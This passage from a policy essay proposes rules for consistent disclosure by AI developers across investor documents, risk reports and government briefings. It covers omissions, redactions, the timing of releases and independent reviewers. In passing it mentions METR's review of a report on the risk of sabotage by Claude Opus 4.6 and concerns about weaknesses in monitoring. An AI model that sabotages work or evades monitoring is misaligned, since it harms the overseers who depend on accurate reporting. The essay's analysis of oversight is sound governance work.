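A rule against contradictions between venues would need careful wording. Because documents such as Anthropic's prospectus and risk report cover different periods, the rule should apply only to claims about the same model, date and test conditions. It should also cover stated confidence. "Not yet by a factor of 2" would break the rule if the private record lists a higher figure as plausible, even though both versions give a central estimate below 2.

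The rule would also have to cover omissions. METR's concern about monitoring came from examples that were missing from the public version, and an omission doesn't contradict anything. A better test is whether an informed reader would reach a different conclusion after seeing the withheld material. If so, the developer should at least say how the conclusion would change. Anthropic could have written that the withheld examples made its monitoring look weaker, without describing any of them.

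In its own reports, METR already tells readers how much the withheld information matters without revealing it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states at the start that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

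Simultaneous release works better for investors and the public than for governments. The SEC's Regulation FD already requires listed companies that give important information to analysts or likely traders to publish it at the same time. The rule doesn't stop a company from telling the government first, and it shouldn't do so for a security flaw, because defenders need time to prepare. A fixed end date for the private period, a list of everyone who knows and a ban on their trading would limit the damage from early disclosure.

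The companies and the government could have made their December announcements at the same time, since the companies were already consulting officials on timing. Instead, the companies confirmed their role three days after the government's warnings. A single statement, preferably released while the stock market was closed, could have explained how a threat can be significant but not immediate. The joint statement came out on a Saturday, when the stock market was closed but bitcoin was still trading.

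An outside reviewer who sees every version would be the most useful of these safeguards. METR (2026) did this for a single report in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It saw five passages missing from the public version and judged the redactions against four criteria. Someone comparing reports across all the venues would also need a security clearance, as well as early access to the prospectus, which would make them an insider under securities law. Few organisations could do the job, and a company should not be able to choose or dismiss the one that does.

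The Next Web reports that Anthropic also had Claude check whether the draft August report misrepresented, left out or needlessly redacted anything the company knew. A model can read far more internal records than a human reviewer, and it might catch a slip like the miscounted survey answer. But Claude is Anthropic's product, and the report is about whether such models can be trusted, so Claude's approval should reassure nobody outside the company. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's mission, could have requested an outside review of the report but had not.

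A reviewer could be useful without revealing secrets. For example, a reviewer who knew when the cryptographic findings were made could compare those dates with what Anthropic knew and told investors on October 26, then publish only whether the prospectus left out something it should have included.
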